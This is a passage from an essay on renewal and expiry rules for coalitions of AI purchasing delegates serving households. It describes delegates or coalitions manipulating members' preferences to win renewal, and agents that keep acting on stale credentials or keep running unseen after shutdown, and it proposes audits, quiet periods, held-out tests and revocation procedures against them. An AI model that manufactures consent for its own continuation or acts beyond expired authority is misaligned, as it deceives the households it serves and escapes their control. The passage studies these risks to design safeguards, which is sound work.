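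Some changes of mind are legitimate, however. A household might come to value the coalition because its delegate taught it how the electricity market works. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or rules out too much that is useful. Under their strictest proposal, a system is acceptable only if it does at least as well as no system by every set of preferences the person could come to have. A coalition that saved a household 300 dollars a year would probably pass, because the household would approve whether or not it still cared about prices. One that cost the household 200 dollars would fail, because the household would have objected while it still compared suppliers.

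Sharma and colleagues' later study gives some idea of whether real training creates this incentive. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the answers that people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used such a model to pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the model neither encouraged them, as user ratings might have done, nor corrected the problem. The test covered individual answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained delegates on renewals over several years.

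### Controlling the question

Whoever runs a renewal can also affect the result without changing anybody's opinion of the coalition, for example by choosing when to hold the vote. Households will have the benefits fresh in their minds if the coalition pays its yearly rebate in the week before the vote, but they may be less willing to renew just after a price rise.

A coalition can also combine the renewal with something popular, as some supporters of Section 702 hoped to do with the defence bill. Suppose the coalition wants to lengthen its term from one year to ten, and 600 of the 1,000 households are against this. If it puts the longer term and a 50-dollar discount into a single question, 250 of those 600 may accept the longer term to get the discount. The proposal then passes by 650 votes to 350.

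A coalition can also rewrite the sunset clause. The Trade Desk, an American advertising technology company, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. According to the law firm Sidley, the chief executive and co-founder, Jeffrey Green, controls about 53% of the votes through his Class B shares. In December 2020, The Trade Desk (2020) announced that shareholders had approved converting all Class B shares into Class A shares no later than 22 December 2025.

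Three months before that date, the company asked its shareholders to move it to 22 December 2035. The ballot, listed by Boardroom Alpha, combined the extension with a waiver of jury trials in the company's internal legal disputes, so shareholders could not vote for one without the other. In *Double Trouble*, Grogan-Fenn (2025) criticised the company for putting two very different subjects in one resolution.

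In the company's defence, a special committee of independent directors had considered the extension and, with the rest of the board, recommended it. According to Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* (2025), the board said it wanted to keep the company's strategic flexibility and its long-term leadership under Green. It also pointed to strong growth and shareholder returns under the existing structure. These may be good reasons, and shareholders who disagree can sell their shares, which a household can't do with its membership.

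But good results under Green's control don't explain why the extension had to share a ballot item with jury trials, or settle who should decide. If moving the date takes only a simple majority of all votes, Green can move it by himself. The 2020 proposals needed two thirds of all votes and a separate majority among Class A shareholders, so he could not have passed them alone. Approval by the other shareholders in a separate vote is much better evidence that they want the arrangement to continue.

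The same problem would arise in a coalition that gave households votes in proportion to their deposits. If the founders held 53% of the deposits and a simple majority could amend the rules, they could postpone the sunset date whenever it came near, or abolish it, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995.

### How it can happen without intent

According to the FTC, some of Amazon's managers knew what their cancellation process was doing. A coalition could create a similar process by accident. Suppose it sends two versions of its renewal message to different households and keeps the one that brings in more renewals. After twenty such tests, it may have a very effective message without anyone having asked whether it works by informing people or by confusing them. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence fits such cases because it doesn't depend on intent. They compare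 how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

Expiry can also favour manufactured renewal when no coalition changes its behaviour at all. Imagine 100 coalitions, of which 10 happen to use practices that raise their chance of renewal from 80% to 95% a term. After n terms, the expected share of survivors that use them is

10 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (10 × 0.95ⁿ + 90 × 0.80ⁿ)

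| Terms completed | Survivors that use the practices | Other survivors | Share that use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 21% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 38% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 78% |

The coalitions that use these practices become a majority of the survivors after 13 terms. That takes 13 years with yearly terms and 65 years with five-year terms, if renewal rates are the same for both. Shorter terms give members more chances to leave, but they also filter out the more honest coalitions faster.

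These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out new coalitions. If a new coalition replaced each one that lapsed, and one newcomer in ten used the practices, the share of coalitions using them would settle at about 31%. A coalition with a 95% chance of renewal lasts 20 terms on average and one with an 80% chance lasts five, so coalitions that use the practices accumulate even though few newcomers do. The share would be higher if newcomers copied the procedures of the oldest coalitions, which would be natural.

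### Whether survivors might simply be better

Good service also helps a coalition survive. If the ten coalitions had a 95% renewal rate because they saved their members more money, every number in the table would be the same, and the result would be welcome, since sunset clauses are largely meant to select coalitions through renewal. We therefore can't tell from a coalition's long survival whether it serves its members or manages them.

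As with renewal rates in general, comparing members who gain with members who lose is more informative. In this invented example, two coalitions of 1,000 households each keep 950.

| | Good service | Manufactured renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Households that gain from membership | 950 | 800 |
| Of those, renewed | 940 (99%) | 760 (95%) |
| Households that lose from membership | 50 | 200 |
| Of those, renewed | 10 (20%) | 190 (95%) |

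Most households that lose money leave the first coalition, while in the second they renew as often as everyone else. This doesn't prove that the second coalition manufactured its renewal. Some households may have reasons to stay that don't appear in the accounts, such as wanting to support their neighbours. Forgetfulness could also produce a similar pattern if silence counts as renewal.

If renewals fall sharply after a coalition shortens its cancellation form or stops its delegates from arguing for renewal, the form or the arguments were probably keeping people in. A coalition that people value would lose few members after such a change. Later regret is also informative, since people who renewed on good information should seldom regret it a few months later.

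None of these signs would reliably reveal a change in preferences, because households that had stopped caring about prices would stay after the pressure ended and regret nothing. Detecting the change would require comparing members' current preferences with those of similar households that never joined, or with what the members said they wanted when they signed up. A coalition could also manufacture renewals while serving its members well. This would make little difference while the service was good, but it would keep the coalition going after the service got worse.

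## Running a renewal that shows what principals want

A coalition that wants to be renewed can hide a household's losses by reporting an average, combine two questions into one, or make leaving tedious. The renewal procedure below can make all of this harder. No coalition of delegates has tried it, but American public bodies have long used versions of some of its steps. The timings are illustrative.

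| When | Step |
|---|---|
| At the founding | The agreement fixes the question and the date |
| Eight weeks before the decision | An outside auditor sends each household an account of its results |
| From then on | Households can consult an adviser with no stake in the coalition |
| The last week | The coalition and its delegates stop discussing the renewal |
| The decision | Each household answers in private |
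| The next 30 days | Any household can change its answer |
| After that | The body that ran the renewal publishes the count |

### The question and the account

The founders should write the question before anyone knows how well the coalition will perform. They could keep Rousseau's two questions separate, one about the pool and one about the present agent. If an ordinary vote can change the wording or the date, a coalition that expects to lose the renewal vote can change them.

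The account should give each household's own result first. Members may save 300 dollars on average, but a household with solar panels that lost 200 needs to know that. The founding agreement also has to specify what the auditor compares the coalition's price with, because a coalition that chose the comparison each year would choose the most flattering one. A household might save 300 dollars compared with the most expensive supplier in town but only 40 compared with the cheapest.

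### An adviser with no stake in the coalition

Oregon has tried a human version of the adviser. Its Citizens' Initiative Review has a demographically balanced random sample of 20 to 24 registered voters study one ballot measure for four or five days. They question independent experts and campaigners from both sides, then write a page with the main facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

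Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled survey experiments on thirteen of these panels, held in five states between 2010 and 2018. They randomly varied what 10,872 voters read and asked them whether factual claims about the measure were true. Voters who had not read the panel's statement answered 44% correctly. Reading it raised that by about 10 percentage points, although the paper also reports about 60% for readers, which would be a gain of 16. Voters who read only the panel's statement answered 50% correctly, compared with 44% for those who read only the state's official guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally.

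The average effect was small, at 0.18 of a standard deviation, and the first panel's statement produced no improvement. Sixty-nine claims had enough answers to analyse separately. Readers were significantly more accurate on 33 of them and significantly less accurate on three, though with so many tests those three could be due to chance. A coalition could therefore expect a good adviser to correct some misunderstandings, but not most.

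An adviser can also sway the decision. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* found that one panel's statement changed how readers intended to vote. The adviser should therefore set out facts and arguments without recommending an answer. *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) argues that readers of panel statements can use what they learn to make up their own minds instead of following endorsements.

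Someone also has to pay the adviser. According to a document from the Oregon Legislature, Oregon put its review into state law but appropriated no public money for it, so the organisers had to find private donors. *Oregon Statutes § 250.149* (2026), as published by Counsel Stack, requires the commission in charge to determine four months before each general election whether it has enough money to do its work. News From The States reported that in 2026, for the first time since 1966, the ballot had no citizens' initiative, which left nothing for a panel to study.

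If a coalition could cut its adviser's budget after a critical report, the adviser would have a reason to please it. The founders could avoid this by setting aside a fixed fee that the adviser receives whatever the result. A panel like Oregon's would cost too much for a yearly renewal among 1,000 households. Paying 24 people 150 dollars a day for five days comes to 18,000 dollars, or 18 dollars per household. An AI adviser could talk to every household for much less.

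### Whether an AI adviser can be independent

If one company supplies both the adviser and the coalition's delegates, it may earn more when households stay in the coalition. Using an adviser from another developer removes that conflict of interest, but the adviser may still make the same mistakes as the delegates.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are especially likely to share errors if they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers, on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This result is less certain because some of the outcomes may have been in the models'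 training data.

Consulting several AI advisers may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the correct answer was often outvoted. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, shared errors make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

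Suppose the coalition's model and the adviser's model each overlook 10% of the errors in the accounts. If they err independently, both overlook the same error only 1% of the time. If their oversights have a correlation of 0.75, the chance that both miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.078

or nearly 8%, so the adviser catches only about a fifth of what the coalition's model missed.

These studies suggest that an AI adviser could overlook a problem for the same reason the coalition did. They tested legal knowledge, forecasting and similar tasks, so they don't show that an adviser would favour renewal. The auditor could test for shared blind spots by planting errors in practice accounts and comparing which ones each model misses. If the models miss mostly the same errors, the households need a different adviser, or a person to check the current one's work.

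### The quiet period

The best-known quiet period applies to votes on whether to have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs these elections for most American private-sector employees. In the 1948 General Shoe case, the board compared an election to a laboratory experiment, which should take place under conditions "as nearly ideal as possible". *NLRB Regulation of Campaign Tactics* (Getman, Goldberg and Herman, 1975) explains that the board can throw out a result and order a new election because of threats, promised benefits or deceptive tactics.

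The NLRB then restricted the timing of speeches in *Peerless Plywood Company* (1953). On the afternoon before an election, the company had assembled its employees to hear a speech against the union, which then lost by 29 votes to 20. The speech contained no threats, but the board cancelled the result. It ruled that neither employers nor unions may give election speeches to mass meetings on company time in the 24 hours before an election. Such speeches, it argued, create a "mass psychology" and give one side the last word. Both sides could still distribute leaflets, or hold meetings that employees attended voluntarily on their own time.

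One board member, Murdock, called the limit arbitrary. An employer could give a half-hour speech that ended exactly 24 hours before the vote, but the same speech half an hour later would invalidate the election. He also objected that an employer could not call a meeting to correct a false leaflet the union handed out the night before. A coalition could meet the second objection by letting the adviser issue corrections during the quiet period.

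The rule covers only mass meetings, which is a more serious gap for delegates. In a later case, the NLRB found no violation when a plant manager spoke to every voter individually on the morning of the election. Delegates normally talk to their households one at a time, so a coalition that copied the American rule would not restrict their main means of persuasion. The coalition's quiet period should also cover private conversations and rebates timed to arrive that week. A delegate could still answer questions about a bill but would refer questions about renewal to the adviser.

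Someone also has to enforce the silence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several organisations' agents share a system, no single organisation can control all of it. The founding agreement would therefore have to bind every company that supplies a delegate.

The 24-hour rule still appears to be in force. In 2016 the board extended it for postal elections, in a decision that Venable (2016) identifies as *Guardsmark*. The ban now begins 24 hours before the ballots go out and lasts through the election, according to Hinshaw's *Captivating! NLRB Reverses 57-Year-Old Decision, Expands "Captive Audience" Rule*. This longer ban is closer to what a coalition needs, because households answering from home won't all decide on the same day.

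A broader American restriction may not last. In November 2024 the board ruled that employers can't compel employees to attend anti-union meetings at any time. Its general counsel now wants it to reverse that ruling, according to Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Requests Reversal Of Ban On Employer “Captive Audience” Meetings*. By custom, the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and Republicans gained a third seat in August 2026. Mondaq's *A New NLRB Majority* predicts that they will make compulsory meetings lawful again. The 2024 ruling still applied on 19 November 2026, when Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) listed the decisions under attack, which did not include the 24-hour rule. Fifteen states also restrict compulsory meetings, and employers are challenging those restrictions in court, according to National Law Review's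 *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026).

This experience provides little evidence on whether a quiet period changes votes. Getman and colleagues criticised the board for never testing its assumptions about voters and for refusing to hear evidence on whether a tactic had influenced anyone. They studied 31 elections themselves, but Goldberg, Getman and Brett acknowledge in *Union Representation Elections* (1981) that neither side gave a last-minute speech in any of them.

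### Private answers, second thoughts and the count

A household should send its answer to the body that runs the renewal, without going through its delegate. If the delegate reads the household's messages, the household may need a paper form or a separate login. The coalition must learn who has left, but it doesn't need the names until the 30-day cooling-off period ends. If it had them sooner, it could spend that time trying to win back the households that said no, so the quiet period should also last until the cooling-off period ends.

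The cooling-off period works easily when each household renews only for itself. In a collective vote, it conflicts with secrecy, because nobody can take back an anonymous ballot. To allow withdrawals, the counting body would have to keep a confidential record of how each household voted, and the households would have to trust that body not to leak it.

The published count should show how many households said yes, said no, did not answer, renewed by standing instruction, or changed their minds afterwards. It would not show how much the coalition's own campaign contributed to the result, and measuring that requires a separate test.

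### Testing the coalition's influence with a held-out group

The counting body can measure the campaign's effect by keeping some randomly chosen households out of it. Suppose it selects 100 of the 1,000. For the eight weeks before the decision, these households get the audited account and hear about the renewal only from the independent adviser. Their delegates continue to buy electricity but don't discuss the renewal. The other 900 households hear from both the adviser and the coalition until the quiet period begins.

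In this invented example, 828 of the 900 renew, or 92%, but only 78 of the 100 held-out households do. Random selection makes the groups similar on average, so the gap of 14 points is an estimate of the campaign's effect. The 95% interval around it is

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 900 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100) = 0.14 ± 0.083

or about 6 to 22 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The best estimate is that the campaign produced 126 of the 828 renewals, though the true number could plausibly be as low as 50 or as high as 200. Without the test, observers would see only that 906 of the 1,000 households had renewed.

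Most of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the held-out group. If it had 200 households and the same renewal rates, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 20 points. With only 100, the comparison can easily miss a smaller effect. If 87% of the held-out group had renewed, for example, the gap would be 5 points and the interval would run from about −2 to 12, which includes zero.

#### Influence is not always wrongful

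The gap measures all of the campaign's influence, including honest persuasion. If the coalition told the 900 households about a coming tariff change that would double their savings, and the adviser didn't mention it, the held-out group would renew less often because it knew less. Some households in that group would leave by mistake.

A third group can help separate the effect of information from that of pressure. These households would also hear only from the adviser, but it would pass on every factual claim in the coalition's campaign that it had verified. If 91% of them renewed, the missing facts would explain nearly all of the gap. If only 79% did, something else in the campaign must have kept households in the coalition. To avoid harming the held-out households, the counting body could record their answers and then send them the same facts, so they could change their minds during the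 cooling-off period.

It also matters which households the campaign affected. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 households gain from membership and 200 lose, with the same split in both groups.

| | Heard the campaign | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Households that gain | 666 of 720 renewed (92.5%) | 74 of 80 renewed (92.5%) |
| Households that lose | 162 of 180 renewed (90%) | 4 of 20 renewed (20%) |

The campaign had no effect on households that were saving money, so the whole gap comes from households that were losing money. Unless those households had another reason to stay, this is strong evidence of wrongful influence. If the gap had come from households that were saving money, the campaign might only have reminded them of something worth keeping.

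#### How the test can mislead

Held-out households may hear the coalition's case from neighbours. If a quarter of them did, and reacted as other households had, a measured gap of 14 points would imply a true effect of about 19. The counting body could reduce this problem by assigning whole streets to one group, but it would then need more households for the same precision, because neighbours tend to resemble one another.

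The coalition could also spoil the test by giving the held-out group better service or by moving its campaign to the ninth week before the decision. The test is especially hard to run if the coalition is a single merged agent, because the agent that campaigns among the 900 also serves the other 100 and would have to keep the two apart.

### Warning signs

Some coalitions will be too small for a randomised test, or will refuse one. A court, regulator or member judging the renewal can still look for warning signs in the ordinary records, though each sign may have an innocent explanation.

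| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| The renewal rate stays the same when savings fall sharply | Members value something besides savings |
| Most yes answers arrive within hours of a message or rebate | The message reminded people who had forgotten |
| Many households ask how to leave and then renew | The coalition fixed what they had complained about |
| Personal comments from different households use the same phrases | The form suggested the wording |
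| The coalition replaces its auditor or adviser after a critical report | The report contained serious errors |
| The coalition asks to move the date or reword the question | An emergency, such as a supplier's collapse, made the old terms unworkable |

The link between renewals and performance is probably the most useful of these, because it's hard for a coalition to fake for long. Suppose the average saving falls from 300 dollars to 100 over three years, and a third of the households now lose money. If 92% still renew every year, the households either care little about money or aren't using the account when they decide. The adviser could find out which by interviewing a few dozen of them. A renewal rate that drops after a bad year is reassuring, because households evidently feel free to say no.

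### Persuasion that begins before the quiet period

A coalition that is persuasive enough doesn't need a campaign in the last eight weeks, because it has the whole term to shape what its members think. Union elections give some reason to worry about this. Goldberg and colleagues report interviews with more than 1,000 employees before and after the 31 elections. When the board ordered the vote, 90% had already firmly decided how to vote, and 87% of those voted as they had planned. Rules for the last day therefore come too late to affect most voters. The figures aren't evidence of manipulation, since the employees had formed their views from their working conditions and their attitudes to unions.

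The same study leaves room for late influence to matter. About 12% of all employees abandoned a firm intention, and another 6% had started undecided, which is enough to decide a close election. Goldberg and colleagues also found that unlawful threats and promises moved votes no more than lawful campaigning did. They wanted the board to stop regulating campaign speech and give each side a chance to answer the other. A coalition could combine this right of reply with a quiet period by letting members who oppose renewal write to all the others throughout the term.

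A quiet period would have to be impractically long to undo earlier persuasion. If the effect of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied faded at a steady rate, a week without contact would remove only about 4% to 8% of it. A delegate that talks to its household every day would also keep renewing the effect until the quiet period began.

Parts of the procedure would still work on people the coalition had already won over. A household that admires its delegate may change its mind after reading in the audited account that it lost 200 dollars. People who already want to leave can do so privately, without arguing with anyone. The fixed date also stops a popular coalition from postponing the renewal decision until its opponents have given up.

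The held-out test can start earlier too. About 80 new households join the coalition each year. The counting body could randomly assign 40 of them to delegates that handle their purchases and bills but never discuss the coalition's merits. After three years, with 8% leaving annually, this group would have about 110 members. If it renewed much less often than the newcomers with ordinary delegates, the likely reason would be those delegates' years of conversation about the coalition.

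Even this test would miss influence that comes through the service itself. If households in both groups stopped comparing suppliers because a delegate did their shopping, both groups could renew at 92%. Only a comparison with households that had never joined could reveal that change.

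## Ending a coalition whose consent was not renewed

Suppose the household coalition holds its renewal vote and only 350 of the 1,000 households vote yes, when its rules require 400. Its mandate ends at midnight on the expiry date set in its agreement, but the software that buys electricity doesn't check that date before each order. The supplier and the bank check whether the software holds a valid credential, a digital proof of permission. If nobody cancels the credentials, the coalition can go on buying the next morning, much as American intelligence agencies went on collecting messages after Section 702 lapsed.

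| What outlasts the date | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates' credentials | A token that lets a delegate spend from the pool until March | The bank must refuse it |
| Powers passed on to other agents | A forecasting agent with access to the households' meter readings | It must lose any access that came only from the coalition |
| Tasks already running | An order in the supplier's queue | Somebody must cancel it or pay for it |
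| Pooled money | 500,000 dollars in deposits | Somebody must pay the debts and return the rest |
| Promises to outsiders | A supply contract with a year left | Somebody must perform it or settle it |

### Permission that outlives its reason

Authority becomes stale when the reason for it has ended but the credential still works, a process Surapani and colleagues call "authorization decay". They point out that an expiry date on the token solves only part of the problem, because a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it.

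Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, uses the term "ghost execution" for actions that valid credentials still allow after their purpose has ended. Software can refresh a token without anyone reconsidering the job, so a refreshed token doesn't show that the purpose still exists. Bucci also warns that most systems carry on when they can't complete a check. A coalition should stop in that case, unless stopping would cut off something essential. The document is an unratified draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. It lists ways delegation can fail but doesn't measure how often they occur.

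One remedy is to number the terms. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "authority epochs", which mark each permission with the period in which the system issued it. When the coalition's third term ends, services can refuse every order marked 3, even if its token has not expired. An order from the current term can still be invalid, for example because a household has withdrawn its approval for that purchase, so services need to check for that separately.

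*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes splitting authority into two layers. The owner signs a long-lived permission, called a standing delegation, that sets a maximum scope, a schedule and a fixed end date. The agent can't buy anything with the standing delegation, which only allows the system to create a short-lived permission for each cycle of work, such as one night's electricity order. Before each cycle the system fetches the owner's current instructions, so a limit that a household sets on Tuesday applies to Tuesday night's order.

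For a sunset clause, the end date matters more than the fresh instructions. A silent household doesn't change its instructions, so without an end date the system would find the old ones every night and continue. Short-lived permissions must also end when the standing delegation does. Otherwise, a 24-hour permission issued an hour before the delegation expires would let a delegate keep spending for 23 hours afterward. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for their system but have not yet reported results.

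### Agents that got their power from other agents

The coalition's purchasing agent may have passed some of its authority to a forecasting agent, which may have passed part of that to a third agent. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it launched can keep running unseen. They want interrupting an agent to also interrupt the agents below it.

Ending the coalition should not cut off everything below the supervisor, because some agents work for several parties. If the coalition and a farmers' cooperative have both authorised the forecasting agent to use a weather service, the agent should keep that access after the coalition lapses so that it can continue to serve the farmers.

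Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose a permission when somebody withdraws a delegation. They treat delegations as a network of arrows that starts from trusted sources of authority. An agent keeps the permission if at least one unbroken chain still leads to it, so

agents to cut off = agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it

Liu and colleagues tested this method on 500 recorded runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. In 13 of the 25 set-ups, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. The method correctly identified which agents should lose authority in all 500 runs. In 320 cases, it preserved authority that cutting the whole branch would have removed. The test did not cover whether the news would reach every agent in time.

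When all consents lapse together, software that handles withdrawals one at a time can leave an agent's authority in place. Liu and colleagues prove this for two parties that authorise the same agent. Removing either one leaves the other, so software that considers each withdrawal separately never cuts off the agent. In the household coalition, 1,000 consents expire at the same midnight. If the software checks each one while still counting the other 999 as valid, the purchasing agent passes all 1,000 checks and keeps its authority even though no household still consents. The software must therefore remove all the expired consents before checking what authority remains.

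The rule that one chain is enough doesn't suit every coalition. When one household leaves, the purchasing agent should keep buying for the other 999 but stop spending the leaver's money, so each household needs its own permission. And if a coalition requires 400 supporters, one remaining supporter can't be enough to keep the coalition's agent authorised. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that threshold rules need a different calculation.

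### Orders already on their way

Cancelling a credential may not stop an order that a supplier has already received. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the effect of revocation depends on how far an action has gone. Revocation can block future requests, but stopping a submitted one requires the cooperation of the service that received it. Nobody can recall information that has already reached someone else.

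Suppose a delegate orders $20,000 of electricity just before midnight and gets no confirmation. Revoking the delegate's authority prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. Whoever settles the accounts should set aside $20,000 until the supplier replies.

Two programs can also spend the same money. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a budget of 10 credits, with 9 already spent. Two agents check it at the same moment, each sees one credit left, and each spends it, bringing the total to 11 although each check was correct. This could happen to the pool if one program calculated refunds while another paid a bill. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step.

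Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define when such a system has become quiet, or "quiescent". The old authority must have no remaining way to cause a new action, and there must be a record of everything that services accepted under it during the shutdown. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A central record retires the old authority, so no agent can pass it on or get new permissions under it.
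2. Every service that could act on an order puts up a "fence" and refuses later orders under the old authority.
3. Each service accounts for the orders it accepted before its fence went up, and for leftovers such as scheduled jobs and reservations. Work can continue only if some other current authority supports it.
4. The services match every message sent between them with a receipt, so that nothing is still in transit.

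An independent program then gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" if some old authority is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. An indeterminate verdict never becomes "quiescent" just because time has passed.

Zhu and Wang ran a test in which an agent had already scheduled an action before the shutdown began.

| Shutdown method | Late action |
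|---|---|
| Request cancellation and receive an acknowledgement | Accepted in 2 of 2 runs |
| Retire the old authority centrally, without a fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Retire it centrally and put up a fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |

All 17 test cases, including these runs, produced the results the researchers had specified. A separate checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. But the tests ran on a local system with simulated services, not real banks or suppliers. The guarantee for several companies rests on a mathematical proof that assumes, among other things, that the list of services is complete. A coalition that left one payment account off the list could therefore pass the check and still be able to spend money.

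### Obligations that survive the end

Expiry doesn't cancel existing obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty normally frees the parties from performing it further but preserves the rights and obligations it has already created. Contracts generally work similarly, and their confidentiality and dispute clauses often continue too.

Some agreements also keep their protections in force for years after a party leaves. Lawyers call such a provision a survival clause or, confusingly, a sunset clause. The best-known example is in the Energy Charter Treaty, which took effect in 1998 and lets foreign energy investors take governments to arbitration. A country can leave on a year's notice, but the treaty continues to protect existing investments for another twenty years.

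Italy's departure from the treaty took effect on 1 January 2016. Early that year, Italy refused to let Rockhopper, a British company, produce oil from a field off its Adriatic coast. Rockhopper brought its claim in 2017, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about 190 million euros plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty. The European Union's departure took effect in June 2025, so the clause runs until June 2045 for the EU, although most EU governments deny that it applies between member states.

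Such clauses exist for a good reason, since a company may need decades to recover the cost of a power station and might not build one if a government could withdraw its protection on a year's notice. But 20 years is longer than the 19 Jefferson would have allowed any law. In a coalition with a one-year term, a 20-year survival clause could bind a household for 21 years when it had consented to only one.

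Much shorter periods can also leave expiry with little effect. If the household with solar panels declines to renew but the supply contract binds it for another five years, it loses 1,000 dollars over that time. With a 90-day limit, it would lose about 50 dollars. If the contract had more than about seven months left, paying 120 dollars to end it immediately would cost the household less than staying in it.

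A coalition that expected to lose its vote could sign a ten-year contract in its last month to create obligations that outlast it. Its founding agreement could prevent this by capping the debts that may outlast a term at a quarter of the deposits, or 125,000 dollars, and by banning new contracts that run past the expiry date during the final 90 days. A loan for something durable, such as the shared battery, could exceed the cap if each household agreed to it separately. Suppliers must know about these limits and about the lapse, or they may be able to enforce deals that the coalition had no authority to make.

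Duties that survive the coalition can also protect its members. For example, a supplier that has received the households' consumption records should have to keep them confidential after the coalition ends. As a general rule, the coalition's existing duties can survive its expiry, but it should not be able to take on new ones after that.

### Caretaker powers

Somebody has to carry out the remaining duties, and the households need electricity while they look for another supplier. A lapsed coalition can therefore keep caretaker powers, which are narrow powers to finish its obligations. These are one answer to Madison's fear of an interregnum, but if they are too broad, the old coalition effectively continues without renewed consent.

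Belgium had a caretaker government for most of the 541 days between its June 2010 election and the formation of a new government. By convention, such a government handles only current business. This one also prepared a budget and sent fighter aircraft to Libya. Parliament approved both decisions, and delay might have been worse. But more business becomes urgent the longer a caretaker stays.

The household coalition could use four limits to prevent this:

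- **A closed list of tasks.** The caretaker may keep electricity flowing on the old terms for 30 days, cancel or pay for outstanding orders, settle the supply contract, return deposits and give each household its records. It may do nothing else, however useful. The bank can enforce much of this by accepting payments only to the supplier and to the accounts that the deposits came from.
- **A budget.** The caretaker may spend 10,000 dollars on its own work. The coalition sets this aside during the term, so it doesn't reduce the deposits, and the caretaker returns whatever is left.
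- **A final date.** The caretaker's powers end 90 days after expiry, and it can't extend them. If a dispute is still open, the disputed money goes to an independent trustee.
- **No power to campaign for revival.** The caretaker may not urge households to rejoin, give the membership list to a successor or offer to move deposits into a new coalition. The 350 households that voted yes can start one, but every member has to sign again.

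An outside administrator should wind down the coalition if possible, because an agent that ran it may gain from delay. This is harder after a merger, when the merged agent may be the only one that knows how the accounts work. That agent should hand over its records and instructions before the expiry date, and the administrator should help households set up their own delegates. An administrator for merged agents would probably need to continue service for more than 30 days. Nobody appears to have tested such a design on a coalition of AI agents.

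### From 90 days before expiry to 90 days after

The renewal procedure takes about 12 weeks, from the audited account to the end of the cooling-off period, so preparations for a lapse have to start before anyone knows the result.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −90 | The coalition stops signing contracts that run past day 0. The auditor lists its credentials, agents, scheduled orders and debts. |
| −86 | Households receive the audited account. |
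| −30 | Households decide, and can change their answers until day 0. |
| 0 | The count shows 350 yes votes. Services refuse orders under the old authority, and the caretaker's powers begin. |
| 1 to 30 | The caretaker keeps the electricity on while households find other suppliers. |
| 30 | The caretaker ends the supply contract and pays the supplier. |
| 45 | Households receive most of their deposits. |
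| 90 | The caretaker pays the rest, and its powers end. |

The supply contract still has most of a year to run on day 30, and the supplier accepts 120,000 dollars to end it. Divided equally, that costs each household

120,000 ÷ 1,000 = 120 dollars

and each gets back 500 − 120 = 380 dollars of its deposit. The caretaker pays 330 of this on day 45 and keeps 50 per household, or 50,000 dollars in total, for late claims. If the unconfirmed order for 20,000 dollars turns out to have gone through and the supplier won't cancel it, each household receives another 30 dollars instead of 50.

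The 350 households that voted to renew pay the same as the others. Charging only those that voted against renewal would penalise them for answering truthfully and require the caretaker to know how each household voted.

#### When only some households leave

Now suppose that memberships are individual and the coalition continues without the households that leave. It needs less electricity, so the supplier charges it 120 dollars for each household that leaves. The leavers can pay this from their deposits, or the coalition can refund their deposits in full and charge the households that stay.

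| Households that leave | Supplier's charge | Cost to each leaver, if leavers pay | Cost to each remaining household, if those that stay pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12,000 | $120 | about $13 |
| 400 | $48,000 | $120 | $80 |
| 800 | $96,000 | $120 | $480 |

If the remaining households pay for departures, a household that expects many others to leave has a reason to leave first, because those that stay lose nearly all of their deposits when 800 leave. If the leavers pay, each gets back 380 dollars whatever the others do, and leaving doesn't raise anyone else's costs.

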